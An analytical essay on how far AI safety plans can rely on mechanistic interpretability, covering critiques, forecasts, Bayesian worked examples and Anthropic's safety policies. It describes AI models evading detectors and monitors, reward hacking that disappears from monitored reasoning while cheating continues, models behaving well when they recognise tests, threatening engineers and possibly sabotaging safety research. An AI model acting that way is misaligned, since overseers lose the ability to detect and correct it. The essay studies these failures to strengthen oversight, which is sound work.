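Examples from within the field are more informative. According to Google DeepMind, the work on Sonnet 4.5 started when Anthropic's researchers wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. Christina Lu's team spent a month or two exploring, without a clear goal, what an AI "assistant" is. They found a direction in the activations that seemed to represent the assistant persona, and only then turned to practical questions, such as whether strengthening it would make a model harder to jailbreak. DeepMind's team accepts that this project might have gone nowhere if it had started with a practical task.

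This is good evidence for leaving room for curiosity, but weaker evidence for trying to explain a whole network, because both projects explored striking behaviour in capable models and neither tried to reverse-engineer one. DeepMind's team also attributes the success of Anthropic's researchers partly to their early access to new models, which most researchers don't have, and their unusually good judgement about what to pursue.

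DeepMind's team says undirected research might produce the most important insights, and its members disagree about how much of it to do. After two weeks of exploration, researchers check for signs of progress and can continue if they see them. The team thinks the hard part is working out which ideas are worth persevering with.

### What else could the same people do?

Even research with a good chance of success takes up people who could be doing something else. This is central to the critique by Charbel-Raphaël, who goes through the proposed safety uses of interpretability and concludes that other methods would probably be better for almost all of them. For example, if DeepMind announced that it had discovered deception in a language model, it would more likely have found the deception by ordinary prompting than by interpretability alone. Charbel-Raphaël recommends reading models' written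 reasoning, trying to provoke failures, creating tests for dangerous capabilities and doing the technical work that regulators need.

Part of the complaint was that too many new researchers chose interpretability. At one training programme in June 2023, 14 of the 16 final projects were on interpretability, and interpretability hackathons attracted about three times as many people as other AI safety hackathons. Ngo strongly disagreed with the general argument but thought these numbers showed that people were probably giving interpretability too much weight.

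In a later review, Charbel-Raphaël called the claim about better alternatives "basically right" but marked it as uncertain, with a probability between 30 and 70 per cent. He was more confident that the alternatives had advanced safety more than interpretability had.

One of those alternatives, reading a model's written reasoning, now looks less secure. In 2023 Charbel-Raphaël put the probability at about 60 per cent that models would do their important reasoning in text people could follow, and recommended steering AI development in that direction. The review found that this hypothesis had held up so far, but the written reasoning of the newest models, as described earlier, is becoming a less reliable guide to what they do. If this continues, some of the tasks that other methods did better in 2023 may come to require work on a model's internals, though a probe may still be enough for many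 of them.

### Does the work become more valuable as people leave?

Google DeepMind advises researchers to work on practical tasks. Whether the next researcher should follow that advice depends on what everyone else is doing. If 200 people are trying to explain whole networks, losing one of them reduces the effort by only 0.5%, but if 20 are trying, it reduces the effort by 5%. The advice may therefore be right when it is given but wrong once enough people have followed it.

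Nobody seems to know how many people do this work. In Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* (2025), Eric Ho, whose company benefits from greater interest in the field, guessed that fewer than 150 people in the world were researching interpretability full-time. Wiblin, introducing an interview with Neel Nanda, said the field had grown from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years. Both figures could be right if many of those hundreds work on interpretability only part-time, but they cover the whole field, and only some of these people want complete explanations. DeepMind's team also found it hard to tell whether ambitious work was overcrowded. Both counts predate Anthropic's announcement of December 2026, so the number is probably lower now, unless newcomers have replaced the people who left.

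A shortage of researchers doesn't show that the work is valuable. People may be leaving because they have already tried the best ideas and found them disappointing. Those who remain also lose colleagues who might have checked their results. If the large AI companies leave, the field may lose access to computing power and advanced models, which matters most for expensive methods such as sparse training. Neglect is a better reason to pursue ideas that a small team can afford to test. For example, one commenter on Gao's essay proposed explaining very small models completely before moving on to larger ones.

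### Tools left over from earlier attempts

The ambitious programme has already produced some useful results without reaching its goal. Google DeepMind credits the field with discovering that models plan ahead internally, helping to explain troubling behaviour in real models, and making investigations systematic enough for AI agents to carry out.

While using sparse autoencoders to study why models hallucinate, researchers accidentally found the internal signals for whether a model can recall facts about a person or place. When they steered the model with these signals, it either produced made-up facts about unfamiliar names or answered simple questions with "I don't know."

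We can't count these results in favour of the ambitious programme without knowing what the same people would have achieved by aiming at practical tools from the start. They might have found most of the same things sooner. Past by-products also do more to justify the money and time already spent than to justify spending more, unless we have reason to expect new attempts to be as productive. Parameter decomposition and weight-sparse training might be, since both differ a lot from the dictionaries that disappointed DeepMind's team.

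### Could understanding also speed up AI?

A better understanding of neural networks might help people build more powerful ones. Potts presents this as a strength of interpretability and gives several examples. In 2013 Zeiler and Fergus used a new method of analysing image networks to find one of the best image classifiers of its time. The discovery of induction heads later led to better state space models, an alternative to transformer language models. Similar research improved transformers that process images.

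Charbel-Raphaël's 2023 critique warned that people would find it easier to use insights from interpretability to make models more powerful than to make them safer, because they have clear measures of capability and poor ones of safety. The later review said this worry was probably wrong, because interpretability had not significantly increased capabilities and using it to remove an ability from a model seemed easier than using it to add one.

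This is reassuring about the research so far, but the concern is greatest if the research succeeds completely, as ambitious researchers hope. A readable version of everything an advanced model does would let engineers copy and improve its best parts. Charbel-Raphaël raised this danger in 2023, and the later review still allowed that interpretability might lead to a new kind of AI that learns from much less data. Researchers could keep some results private, as the 2023 critique suggested, but then outsiders could not check them or use them to make other models safer.

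A second commenter on Google DeepMind's statement argued more generally that curiosity also drove much of the AI research that created today's risks. The commenter who had mentioned Newton and Darwin replied that early AI researchers were trying to understand thinking, and that the field put that goal aside when it began making models larger to score better on tests. The same commenter admitted that such explanations are easy to find in hindsight.

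### How much of it should continue?

None of these critics wants the work to stop. Charbel-Raphaël wrote that there should probably be "a non-zero amount of researchers" in interpretability. Google DeepMind wants some researchers in the field to follow their curiosity. The commenter who told Gao that full understanding was unattainable still wanted most of the ambitious research to continue. On the other side, the commenter who made the higher-ceiling argument called pragmatic interpretability "great" and objected only to the whole field switching to it.

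They disagree about what the next researcher should work on, and partly about how much time is left. DeepMind's team plans mainly for AGI arriving soon, because it thinks its efforts matter most in that case, while someone who expects to have longer can take on slower projects. Potts would plan for both short and long timelines. If personally responsible for judging a model's risks, Potts would rely on extensive adversarial testing in the near term and also put serious long-term effort into interpretability, because those tests will eventually stop working as the stakes rise.

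Despite this agreement, none of the critics specifies how large the effort should be. "Non-zero" and "some fraction" could mean five people or several hundred.

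## Why should alignment not depend on it?

Developers have to decide how much their safety plans should depend on researchers succeeding in explaining whole networks, and the case for doing that research doesn't settle the question. Neel Nanda, who runs Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, opposes large cuts to the field but thinks nobody should count on it to find a deceptive AI.

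### An MRI for AI

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, stated the hope most boldly in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025). He wanted the equivalent of a highly precise MRI scan, which would very probably reveal whether a model tends to lie or seek power, where jailbreaks could get past its safeguards, and what it is good and bad at. Developers would scan a model, correct what they found and scan it again. Amodei expected such scans to be a key part of how Anthropic tests and releases its most capable models. He argued that watching a model's behaviour, which a footnote compares to asking someone whether they are a terrorist, could not replace the scans because a deceptive model may behave well on purpose.

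In the essay, Amodei wrote that Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Separately, he bet strongly that a true MRI for AI would exist within five to ten years (between 2030 and 2035).

With 2027 a few weeks away, published results suggest that the goal is still some way off. The auditing tools described earlier miss many planted problems, and Lindsey still lists better monitors of model internals as urgent work. In Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, with goals set in May 2026, interpretability has a more modest role, as one input to broader assessments of how Claude behaves. Anthropic planned to check its assessment methods on models that it had deliberately misaligned. The roadmap also records that by February 2026, without the MRI, Anthropic considered its existing assessments and monitoring good enough to argue that the risk of catastrophic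 sabotage was very low, though not negligible.

### Five things that have to go right

Suppose a developer plans to release powerful models once interpretability has shown them to be safe, and has nothing else that would catch a dangerous one. The plan works only if all of the following happen:

1. Researchers solve the scientific problem.
2. They solve it before anyone builds a dangerous model.
3. Their methods work on that model as well as on the models they studied.
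4. Developers use the methods and act on what they find.
5. When the news is bad, the people who can stop a release believe it.

Nobody knows whether the science will succeed, but Nanda (2025), in *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI*, no longer expects it to. He used to see interpretability as a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards, meaning roughly a 99.9 per cent chance of stopping a catastrophe. One reason he changed his mind is that models seem to have some clean structure but also a long, messy tail of odd rules of thumb, special cases and half-learned behaviour. He guesses that an important ability like deception would be in the clean part, but he can't be sure. He is also not very confident in his forecast, because a new way of training models or a vast number of AI researchers working on the problem could change the outcome.

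The timing looks bad even on Amodei's own estimates. He thought that AI equal to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, three to nine years before his dates for the MRI. To narrow the gap, he asked more scientists to join the field and supported controls on chip exports, which he thought could give democracies a one- or two-year lead to use for interpretability. That lead might be enough if the tools are nearly ready in 2027, but not if they take until 2030. Meanwhile, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reports that Anthropic is developing its systems twice as quickly as it did last year.

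Methods that arrive in time must also work on models nobody has studied yet. Wiblin, interviewing Nanda in July 2025, pointed out that researchers learn from older models, while the danger comes from the newest. If GPT-8 worked very differently from GPT-7, methods that found deception in GPT-7 might fail on GPT-8, just when its developers were rushing to release it. Nanda replied that interpretability is at no greater disadvantage than other safety research. AI can speed it up too, and it needs unusually little computing power because researchers don't have to train language models. But misaligned AI systems might sabotage the research they were helping with, which Nanda thinks is a bigger problem where the results depend on judgement.

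Models that keep learning after release would make this harder. One commenter on Nanda's post expected researchers' interpretations of such models to go out of date quickly. According to a reply, tools would break only if the extra learning used a sizeable share of the computing power of the original training, and anyone with that much computing power would have the resources to update the tools regularly. That answers the concern about resources, but someone still has to notice each time the tools need updating.

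Good interpretability tools protect nobody if developers leave them unused or ignore the results. In 2025 Amodei opposed any law requiring MRI-style scans of models because the practice was too undeveloped for anyone to say what a law should require. He preferred to make companies disclose how they use interpretability before a release. By November 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) listed the ability to look inside a model separately from its developers' willingness, or obligation, not to release it if they see signs of trouble. Cost also matters. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Nanda gave the example of a monitor that would double what Google spends on running Gemini.

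Finally, if interpretability shows that a model is deceptive, people have to believe it. Amodei thought opinion was divided partly because nobody had caught a model "red-handed" thinking deceitful thoughts, and he hoped interpretability would help. But a researcher in AI control (work on keeping AI systems from doing harm even if they want to) replied to Nanda, doubting that anything except behaviour would convince other people that a model was deceptive. Anyone can read a transcript in which a model threatens an engineer, but few people can judge whether a direction in its activations represents deception, and an executive who wants to release the model has a motive to doubt it. Another commenter thought some internal evidence would be persuasive, such as a model thinking about complex bioengineering while it writes a cake recipe. That is plausible, but people would have to trust whoever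 identified the thought as being about bioengineering.

Outsiders also see only what a developer publishes. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes Amodei's admission of this in a September 2026 essay. Anthropic's reports on its models run to hundreds of pages, but, he writes, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

Interpretability can still lead to evidence that persuades people. Nanda expects it to be good at suggesting unexpected explanations for strange behaviour, which researchers can then confirm with other methods. But a plan that needs this confirmation also depends on those methods.

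### What a clean scan is worth

Finding a mechanism for deception can be strong evidence that a model is deceptive, but finding none is weak evidence against deception unless the search covered nearly the whole model. An incomplete search would often miss the mechanism. Nanda asks whether researchers would have to understand 90 per cent of a model to rule out deception, or 99, or 99.99. He said in the interview that he no longer expects anyone to understand enough of a model to rule out deception in the rest.

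One commenter suggested that if researchers really understood 99.9 per cent of a model, they could run that part alone and throw away the rest, along with any deception in it. Another objected that an explanation can carry over things nobody has noticed, for example in exact activation values, and that many pieces that each make sense may do something unexpected together. The second commenter allowed that a stricter standard of understanding might deal with this, but mainly doubted that anyone could reach 99.9 per cent.

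Researchers also can't measure how often they miss deception in a real model, because they have no record of its actual thoughts to check against. They can train a model to deceive and test their methods on it, but a model that began to deceive people without such training might represent its deception differently. Nanda wrote that he would be shocked if probes gave more than 99 per cent confidence in unfamiliar situations on new generations of models. He thought they might do so on a well-studied model in an area where researchers have reasonably good answers to check against.

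*Some Thoughts on Mech Interp*, an essay by a software engineer outside the field, questions whether a model would always have an internal signal for lying. People often settle on a convenient answer and then find reasons for it. A model that did the same, without keeping track of whether its answers were true, might have no such signal. A detector would also have to distinguish planning harm from thinking about harmful plans in order to prevent them, which an AI system that oversees other systems has to do. The engineer still thinks interpretability might catch direct scheming in the near and medium term.

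Weak evidence becomes dangerous when people treat it as strong. Barez and colleagues call false confidence perhaps the most insidious risk of interpretability. In one of their hypothetical cases, a team retrains a model and examines the 1,000 dictionary entries most relevant to malicious behaviour. It finds that none of them contributes to deception and concludes that the model is now safer. But the team never examined the entries with harmless-looking descriptions, which can also contribute to deception.

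Nanda cites a language model that David Bau's research group edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. When asked how to get to the tower, the edited model gave train directions to Rome, so the new fact seemed to have replaced the old one. Later work suggested that the edit had only overridden the old fact without erasing it. If a prompt mentioned the Eiffel Tower and then asked where Barack Obama was born, the model could answer "Rome". Nanda still thinks highly of the original research. But a developer who tried to remove knowledge of biological weapons this way could wrongly conclude that it was gone, as with the unlearning methods described earlier.

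Tools can also stop working without anyone noticing. A steering vector might reduce toxic language on standard tests, for instance, but fail on new slang or in another language without producing an error message. Barez and colleagues recommend that developers keep measuring their tools on live data, combine them with behavioural safeguards, and design systems that fall back on cautious responses when a safeguard fails. A developer who relies on a single tool has nothing to compare it with, and may discover the failure only after it has caused harm.

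### Training against a detector

Amodei's comparison with medicine fails when developers treat the problem and scan again. Unlike a tumour, a model in training adapts to the scanner because, as with the deception probe discussed earlier, evading detection can raise its score as much as fixing the fault. The signal then disappears while the problem remains, so the treatment appears to have worked.

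Researchers have seen this happen with written reasoning. Nanda described work led by Bowen Baker at OpenAI on models that faked passing tests by writing the expected answers into their code. Their reasoning often revealed the cheating. After the researchers trained the reasoning to look better, the models still cheated a good deal but no longer mentioned it.

Nanda expects models to find it harder to evade tools that read their activations, largely because models get little feedback on whether their evasion worked. Training a model on a detector's output would give it that feedback.

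Even if nobody trains on the detector, using it to choose among finished models can have a weaker, slower version of the same effect, as the earlier example of 20 models showed. *Some Thoughts on Mech Interp* raises the concern that a whole field could do this unintentionally. If developers keep rejecting models whose bad behaviour they can see, they will end up with models that behave badly in ways they don't detect. Barez and colleagues add that sufficiently capable models might adapt to published methods, which could lead to an arms race with no clear end.

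A developer can keep one detector out of training and selection and save it for a final check. This works the first time, but if the model fails and the developer retrains it until it passes, the detector has become part of the training. Developers therefore have reason to avoid basing every safeguard on the same signal. Behavioural tests become less reliable in the same way, so this problem does not make them preferable to interpretability.

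### Are the alternatives any better?

Much of the case against relying on interpretability applies to other safety methods, which also have to work, arrive in time, carry over to new models and convince people. Nanda agrees, and thinks that people who call interpretability the only reliable way to find deception judge the flaws of black-box methods more strictly than those of interpretability. In his view, neither approach will give high reliability for superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) without a fundamental breakthrough. He compares a guarantee about a neural network to a guarantee that a particular person will never betray you.

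Black-box methods can also miss dangers, because a safe model and a dangerous one can pass the same tests. This gap first drew safety researchers to interpretability. A commenter on Nanda's post concluded that detecting some dangers may require evidence from a model's internals, and wanted developers to say openly which dangers their methods would miss.

Nanda proposes using several imperfect methods in layers. Safety engineers call this the Swiss cheese model, because a hole in one slice is unlikely to line up with holes in all the others. Besides using the low-compute probes described earlier to trigger slower monitors, developers could edit a model's written reasoning so that the model seems to have ruled out being in a test, or question many copies of it separately and compare their answers. Interpretability would probably not be Nanda's first choice for the first very powerful systems,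 but he thinks it is still worth having, even if other methods are more accurate, as long as its mistakes are different from theirs.

Amodei's essay is closer to this position than its MRI analogy suggests. He expects developers to use scans alongside other methods of training and aligning models, and he argues that the race is not all or nothing because every advance in interpretability helps. Nanda originally wrote his post to refute the claim that interpretability is the only reliable way to detect deception, but he corrected it after rereading the essay and finding that Amodei had not claimed that much. The five conditions are an argument against a plan that needs all of them to hold, but not against adding interpretability to a plan that would be reasonably safe without it.

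A less ambitious use of interpretability might need fewer of these conditions. One commenter argued that developers only need to know whether deception is rising or falling with each generation of models. A nearly aligned model would help people make its successor better aligned, while a deceptive one would try to pass on its own goals, so the trend would indicate whether later models were likely to be more or less aligned. Researchers could measure this trend without a complete list of a model's features. But the detector would have to work equally well on every generation, because if each new model were harder to read, measured deception could fall while actual deception rose.

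### If only understanding would be enough

Layers of protection are most useful when they fail independently, but a system much more capable than people might find the flaws in all of them at once. Some people therefore believe that no combination of imperfect safeguards will be enough for such a system, and that its developers would have to understand it.

Commenters on Nanda's post used chess to argue at length about whether safeguards could give people enough of an advantage over a superintelligence. One expected to beat Stockfish, a chess program that plays far better than any human, if it started without its queen, and suggested that safeguards could give people a similar advantage. Others answered that a superintelligence would know about the safeguards in advance and, unlike Stockfish, could change the rules. One participant had a poor record even against a version of another program,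 Leela, made to play without its queen. A large enough advantage would let people win, but nobody could say how large it would have to be.

Another reply described how understanding might do better. If people knew in enough detail how a model produces intelligence, they could build a new model entirely from parts they understood. The commenter did not expect this soon, but thought a great many AI researchers might manage it. Even then, people would have to decide what the new model should value. Barez and colleagues point out that someone could know, for example, how a model refuses a request without knowing which requests it should refuse.

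Those who think understanding how AI systems work is indispensable can conclude that the world needs more interpretability research. In 2025 Amodei called it "basically unacceptable for humanity to be totally ignorant" of how such powerful systems work, and urged other companies, academics and neuroscientists to work on interpretability. A commenter on *Some Thoughts on Mech Interp* agreed with all its criticisms but still considered interpretability the best realistic chance of survival.

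They can also conclude that AI development should slow down. The engineer who wrote that essay expects interpretability to speed up AI capabilities more than safety, and asks whether the money and talent spent on it would do more good in coordinating a global pause or in agent foundations, the theoretical study of goal-directed systems. Amodei also called for a slowdown in a September 2026 essay. According to Ball, the essay gave two reasons for his change of mind: AI systems were helping to build their successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that in November he disclosed a delay in Anthropic's own training.

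Slower development is compatible with more research and would give researchers more time. It would help even if interpretability never succeeded, because every other safety method would gain the same time. If a superintelligent system is safe only when people understand it, and nobody yet knows how to understand one, developers have a reason not to build it rather than to trust a partial explanation in the meantime.

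## How should the chance of failure enter a decision?

A 10 per cent chance of success can be enough to justify funding research but far too low for a safety plan that depends on that research succeeding. Some simple calculations show why, using illustrative numbers that are not estimates about real models.

### Funding research and relying on it

Suppose a research programme costs 5 units and has a 10 per cent chance of producing a result worth 100. Its expected gain is the chance of success times the value of success, minus the cost:

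0.10 × 100 − 5 = 5

The programme will probably fail, but it is still worth funding. Someone who funded many unrelated programmes like it would lose money on most of them but come out well ahead overall.

Suppose a developer plans to release a powerful model that will be safe only if the same research succeeds. That plan has a 90% chance of failing. The funder risks 5 units, but the developer risks whatever harm an unsafe model might do, and several successful releases can't make up for one catastrophe.

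A fallback greatly reduces the developer's risk. If other safeguards would keep the model safe 95 per cent of the time, whether or not the research succeeds, the plan fails only when both the research and the safeguards fail, which happens 0.90 × 0.05 = 4.5 per cent of the time. Without the research, it would fail 5 per cent of the time. The fallback provides nearly all the protection, even though the research is worth its cost.

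Someone can doubt that mechanistic interpretability will succeed and still think it deserves some investment. The more sceptical participant in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* saw no plausible account of how the research would let anyone check a model for deception, but still called it a reasonable bet for some resources.

### What a clean inspection is worth

Suppose a developer thinks a new model has a 10 per cent chance of being misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers did not intend. Suppose also that an inspection method catches 80 per cent of misaligned models and never raises a false alarm. Out of 1,000 such models, 100 are misaligned, and the method catches 80 of them. The other 20 pass, along with all 900 aligned models. So 20 of the 920 models that pass are misaligned, or about 2.2 per cent.

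Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same answer:

P(misaligned | clean) = P(clean | misaligned) × P(misaligned) / P(clean)

= (0.20 × 0.10) / (0.20 × 0.10 + 1 × 0.90) = 0.02 / 0.92 ≈ 2.2%

The vertical bar means "given", so the left-hand side is the chance that the model is misaligned given a clean result.

A catch rate like 80 per cent may not hold for a new model, since it comes from tests on models trained to misbehave, such as the overt saboteurs in a January 2026 test reported on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*.

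Suppose, then, that there is a 30 per cent chance that the method does not work on the new model at all and would pass it whatever its goals. The chance that a misaligned model passes rises from 20 per cent to 44:

0.30 × 1 + 0.70 × 0.20 = 0.44

Putting this into Bayes' rule gives

(0.44 × 0.10) / (0.44 × 0.10 + 1 × 0.90) = 0.044 / 0.944 ≈ 4.7%

Doubt about the method has more than doubled the remaining risk. Repeating the inspection removes only part of that risk, because repetition doesn't help if the method does not work. Even if each repeat had an independent 80 per cent chance of success whenever the method worked, an endless series of clean results would still leave a 3.2 per cent chance of misalignment. To get below that, the developer needs a different method or better evidence that this one works.

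The starting estimate matters just as much. If the developer had thought the chance of misalignment was 50 per cent and was certain that the original method works, a clean result would lower that chance to about 17 per cent. False alarms mainly affect what a bad result means. If the developer kept the original estimate and the method also flagged 5 per cent of aligned models, the chance of misalignment after a clean result would barely change, but only 64 per cent of flagged models would be misaligned.

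### Safeguards that fail together

If three safeguards each miss 10 per cent of problems and their failures are independent, all three together will miss only 0.1 per cent of problems (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001).

But suppose that 2 per cent of the time, a single cause defeats all three. Each safeguard still misses 10 per cent of problems overall, so it must miss a smaller share, q, of the remaining 98 per cent:

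0.02 + 0.98q = 0.10, so q ≈ 0.082

All three miss = 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.082³ ≈ 2.1%

That is about 20 times the figure for independent failures, and testing each safeguard separately would not reveal the difference. Adding a fourth safeguard with the same weakness would reduce the total only to 2.0 per cent, while making the shared cause half as common would reduce it to 1.1 per cent.

Several shared causes of failure are plausible. A model that recognises tests can behave well in all of them, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did, and if researchers check a probe only during those tests, they may never test it on the behaviour it is supposed to detect. A model that plans without writing its plans down could evade every monitor that reads text.

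AI systems might also interfere with the evidence itself. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, warns that systems used inside AI companies may have opportunities to manipulate their successors' training and the evidence about their safety. In a risk report on a model in limited release, Anthropic relied on several safeguards, including alignment assessments and internal monitoring. It also judged that the model was not good enough at deception to invalidate the company's evidence. If that judgement were wrong, more than one safeguard could fail.

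Automated interpretability has a similar weakness. Barez and colleagues point out that a model that writes explanations can repeat the same systematic error for every feature it analyses, whereas human investigators are somewhat independent. A developer that uses one family of models to explain activations, run audits and read transcripts may have fewer independent safeguards than it appears to. Deadlines can also weaken several safeguards at once by leaving too little time for any of them.

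A developer can look for shared causes of failure by planting problems in models and counting how often every safeguard misses the same one. To be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 0.1 per cent of such problems get past every safeguard, the developer would need to plant about 3,000 varied problems and have none get past them all. Even then, the planted problems might not include the kind of deception that defeats every safeguard.

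### Few published forecasts

The 10 per cent chance of success in the funding example is an assumed figure, not anyone's forecast. Few researchers seem to have published a probability that ambitious interpretability will succeed, and those who comment on its prospects mostly do so without numbers. In April 2025 Amodei saw "a real chance of success" for his MRI for AI. According to Wiblin's summary of their July 2025 interview, Neel Nanda had gone from seeing a "low chance of incredibly big deal" to a "high chance of medium big deal". Eric Ho of Goodfire predicted that people would fully decode neural networks by 2028, according to *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*, an interview published by the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, but the interview's introduction gives no probability.

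The most clearly defined forecasting question is on Manifold, a site where people bet play money on future events. In May 2026, traders put the chance at 26 per cent that, by the end of the year, we will understand at least one useful internal pattern in a language model that AI and cognitive science would not have recognised in 2006. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, will judge the outcome, but the estimate is not his. Finding where a model stores the location of the Eiffel Tower would not count, because programmers could already represent such facts in 2006. A single new pattern would be enough, which is a much lower bar than a complete explanation.

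Manifold's question *What percentage of mechanistic interpretability is solved for GPT-2?* is closer to the ambitious goal. The problem counts as solved when researchers generally accept that they understand most of GPT-2's computations well enough to explain and predict its behaviour reliably. The market stood at 33 per cent in April 2026, but this is hard to read as a probability of complete success because only eight people had traded and the question is about how much is solved.

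In December 2022 Nanda listed 200 open problems in the field. A third market, Manifold's *By 2025, percent of 200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability solved?* (2023), ended at 14 per cent. Despite its title, it measured the share of problems with any work recorded on the list.

None of this justifies a precise estimate, but a decision may not need one. In the funding example, the programme is worth its cost if the chance of success is above 5 per cent, so people who put that chance at 2 per cent and 40 per cent will disagree about whether to fund it. They should still agree that a developer who would accept only one failure in a thousand should not rely on it, since that would require a 99.9 per cent chance of success.

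### What changes the value of the bet

Other facts can matter as much as the chance of success. The table changes the funding example in one way at a time.

| Change | Calculation | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 × 100 − 5 | 5 |
| Two in five successes come too late to use | 0.06 × 100 − 5 | 1 |
| Others would probably succeed anyway, so the money adds only 2 percentage points | 0.02 × 100 − 5 | −3 |
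| Failed research still produces tools worth 3 | 0.10 × 100 + 0.90 × 3 − 5 | 7.7 |
| The funder can stop halfway if a milestone is missed | 0.09 × 100 − 3.4 | 5.6 |

Time may be the most pressing of these. Anthropic considers it plausible that its systems could automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027. Barez and colleagues rate ambitious interpretability as long-term and hard to scale, but highly robust to deception by the model. They rate pragmatic interpretability as short-term and easy to scale, with medium robustness. These ratings are judgements, not measurements, but they suggest that ambitious interpretability is less likely than pragmatic interpretability to be ready in time, and harder to replace.

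Nanda could become less ambitious without giving up on the field because partial results are valuable. A 10 per cent chance of something worth 100 and a 50 per cent chance of something worth 20 have the same expected value. A funder might be indifferent between them, but a developer who needs a working tool next year would much prefer the second.

The last row of the table depends on noticing failure. Suppose the funder pays 2.5 units at the start and another 2.5 after a milestone. A programme that will eventually succeed meets the milestone 90 per cent of the time, and one that will fail meets it 30 per cent of the time. By Bayes' rule, meeting the milestone raises the chance of success from 10 to 25 per cent:

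(0.90 × 0.10) / (0.90 × 0.10 + 0.30 × 0.90) = 0.09 / 0.36 = 25%

Missing the milestone lowers the chance of success to about 1.6 per cent, which is too low to justify spending another 2.5 units. The programme meets the milestone 36 per cent of the time, so the average cost falls to 2.5 + 0.36 × 2.5 = 3.4 units. The funder occasionally abandons a programme that would have worked, but loses less this way than it saves by stopping programmes that would have failed.

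Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried sparse autoencoders on practical tasks. The team thinks that without those trials, it would have struggled to conclude with any confidence that the method deserved less effort. Funders may never see a reason to stop a programme that can always report a better score.

### Planning for easy and hard versions of the problem

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) describes a way to plan for three scenarios without assigning them probabilities. In the optimistic scenario, existing training methods are already largely sufficient to make advanced AI safe. In the intermediate scenario, catastrophe is a real possibility, but enough focused work can prevent it. In the pessimistic scenario, nobody can solve the safety problem, so nobody should build very advanced AI. Anthropic chose a "portfolio" of research that would be useful across these scenarios.

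Mechanistic interpretability was a "big, risky bet" in that portfolio. Anthropic thought it might be the best bet at the harder end of the intermediate scenario, while refining existing training methods might achieve a lot at the easier end. The company also hoped interpretability would help show which scenario was real. If its other research went well, it expected to produce models that passed even very hard tests, which could mean either that the problem was easy or that the models were deceiving their testers.

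If honest and deceptive models are equally likely to pass a test, then by Bayes' rule a 10 per cent chance of deception is still 10 per cent after a model passes. Anthropic thought that telling honest models from deceptive ones would be nearly impossible with other approaches and "merely very difficult" with interpretability.

A portfolio of approaches keeps the failure of one from ruining the whole plan. But if interpretability fails, developers also lose what Anthropic saw as the best way to judge how much danger they face. Anthropic's rule was to act as though the pessimistic scenario might be true until there was enough evidence against it. By that rule, a failure of interpretability is a reason for more caution, even if every behavioural test looks good.

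In April 2025, traders on Manifold's *How difficult will Anthropic say the AI alignment problem is?* gave the intermediate scenario a 56 per cent chance. The market had only seven traders, and they were predicting what Anthropic would say before 2030, which may differ from how hard the problem is.

### What a safety framework asks of interpretability

Anthropic has invested heavily in interpretability, but its *Responsible Scaling Policy* relies little on it. For AI systems with extensive access to sensitive assets, the policy recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that the systems will not carry out sabotage that makes a global catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic expects this argument to combine restrictions and code review, monitoring, tests of whether a model can commit sabotage unnoticed, and evidence that it is not inclined to deceive people. Interpretability could provide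 some of the evidence about deception, but the recommendation does not require it.

Anthropic promises in its policy that, once AI can automate AI research, its alignment assessments will meaningfully incorporate mechanistic interpretability. The policy does not specify what share of a model researchers must explain or what error rate is acceptable.

Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) included a goal for interpretability to provide "meaningful signal beyond behavioral methods alone" by 1 October 2026. The company had only moderate confidence in this part of its plan for alignment assessments and high confidence in the other parts. It warned that applying interpretability to a new model might take longer than the time available before release.

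Anthropic retired the goal on 19 October. It reported that all its recent system cards, which are its public reports on models, included evidence from interpretability. It also reported that it had tested its safety arguments less extensively than intended. Including the evidence in every report is a weaker achievement than showing that it revealed something other tests had missed, although the audit of Sonnet 4.5 did show this. Anthropic's roadmap of the same date contains no new alignment goal with a target date.

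Failure to produce such evidence would not automatically stop a release. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original policy committed Anthropic to pausing if it did not have adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The current policy commits it to delay only in certain competitive situations. For example, if Anthropic clearly leads with a highly capable model, it must wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too. Its chief executive and responsible scaling officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate, and some decisions also need approval from its board and an oversight trust.

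### Milestones, fallbacks and limits

Funders should decide in advance which results would lower their confidence in the ambitious programme, and by when. A lack of progress on all of the following over the next two years, despite much more AI labour, would count heavily against it:

- **Small networks.** Researchers calculate the accuracy of ARC's 432-weight network from its weights at least as efficiently as they could estimate it by testing.
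- **Larger models.** Short explanations of a language model recover much more than a tenth of its training compute, and do not get worse as models grow.
- **Transfer of ability.** Researchers use an explanation of a large model to bring a small one 80 per cent of the way to the large one's performance, on a task where the large model is far better. A participant in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* suggested this test. Explaining only what both models can already do would not pass it.
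- **Rare events.** Researchers estimate the chance of a precisely defined rare output more accurately than black-box methods can with the same computing power. *Low probability estimation*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, argues that black-box methods are unlikely to be good enough. If one input in a billion triggers a behaviour, a million random tests have only about a 0.1 per cent chance of finding it.

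Developers also need a fallback for each use of interpretability, and they should test it before they need it. Other methods already described offer some candidates:

| Use of interpretability | Fallback if it does not work |
|---|---|
| Finding hidden goals before release | Varied black-box audits and searches of the training data |
| Detecting sabotage as it happens | Monitoring of actions, with human approval for irreversible ones |
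| Reducing a model's awareness of tests | More realistic tests, and less weight on good behaviour in tests |
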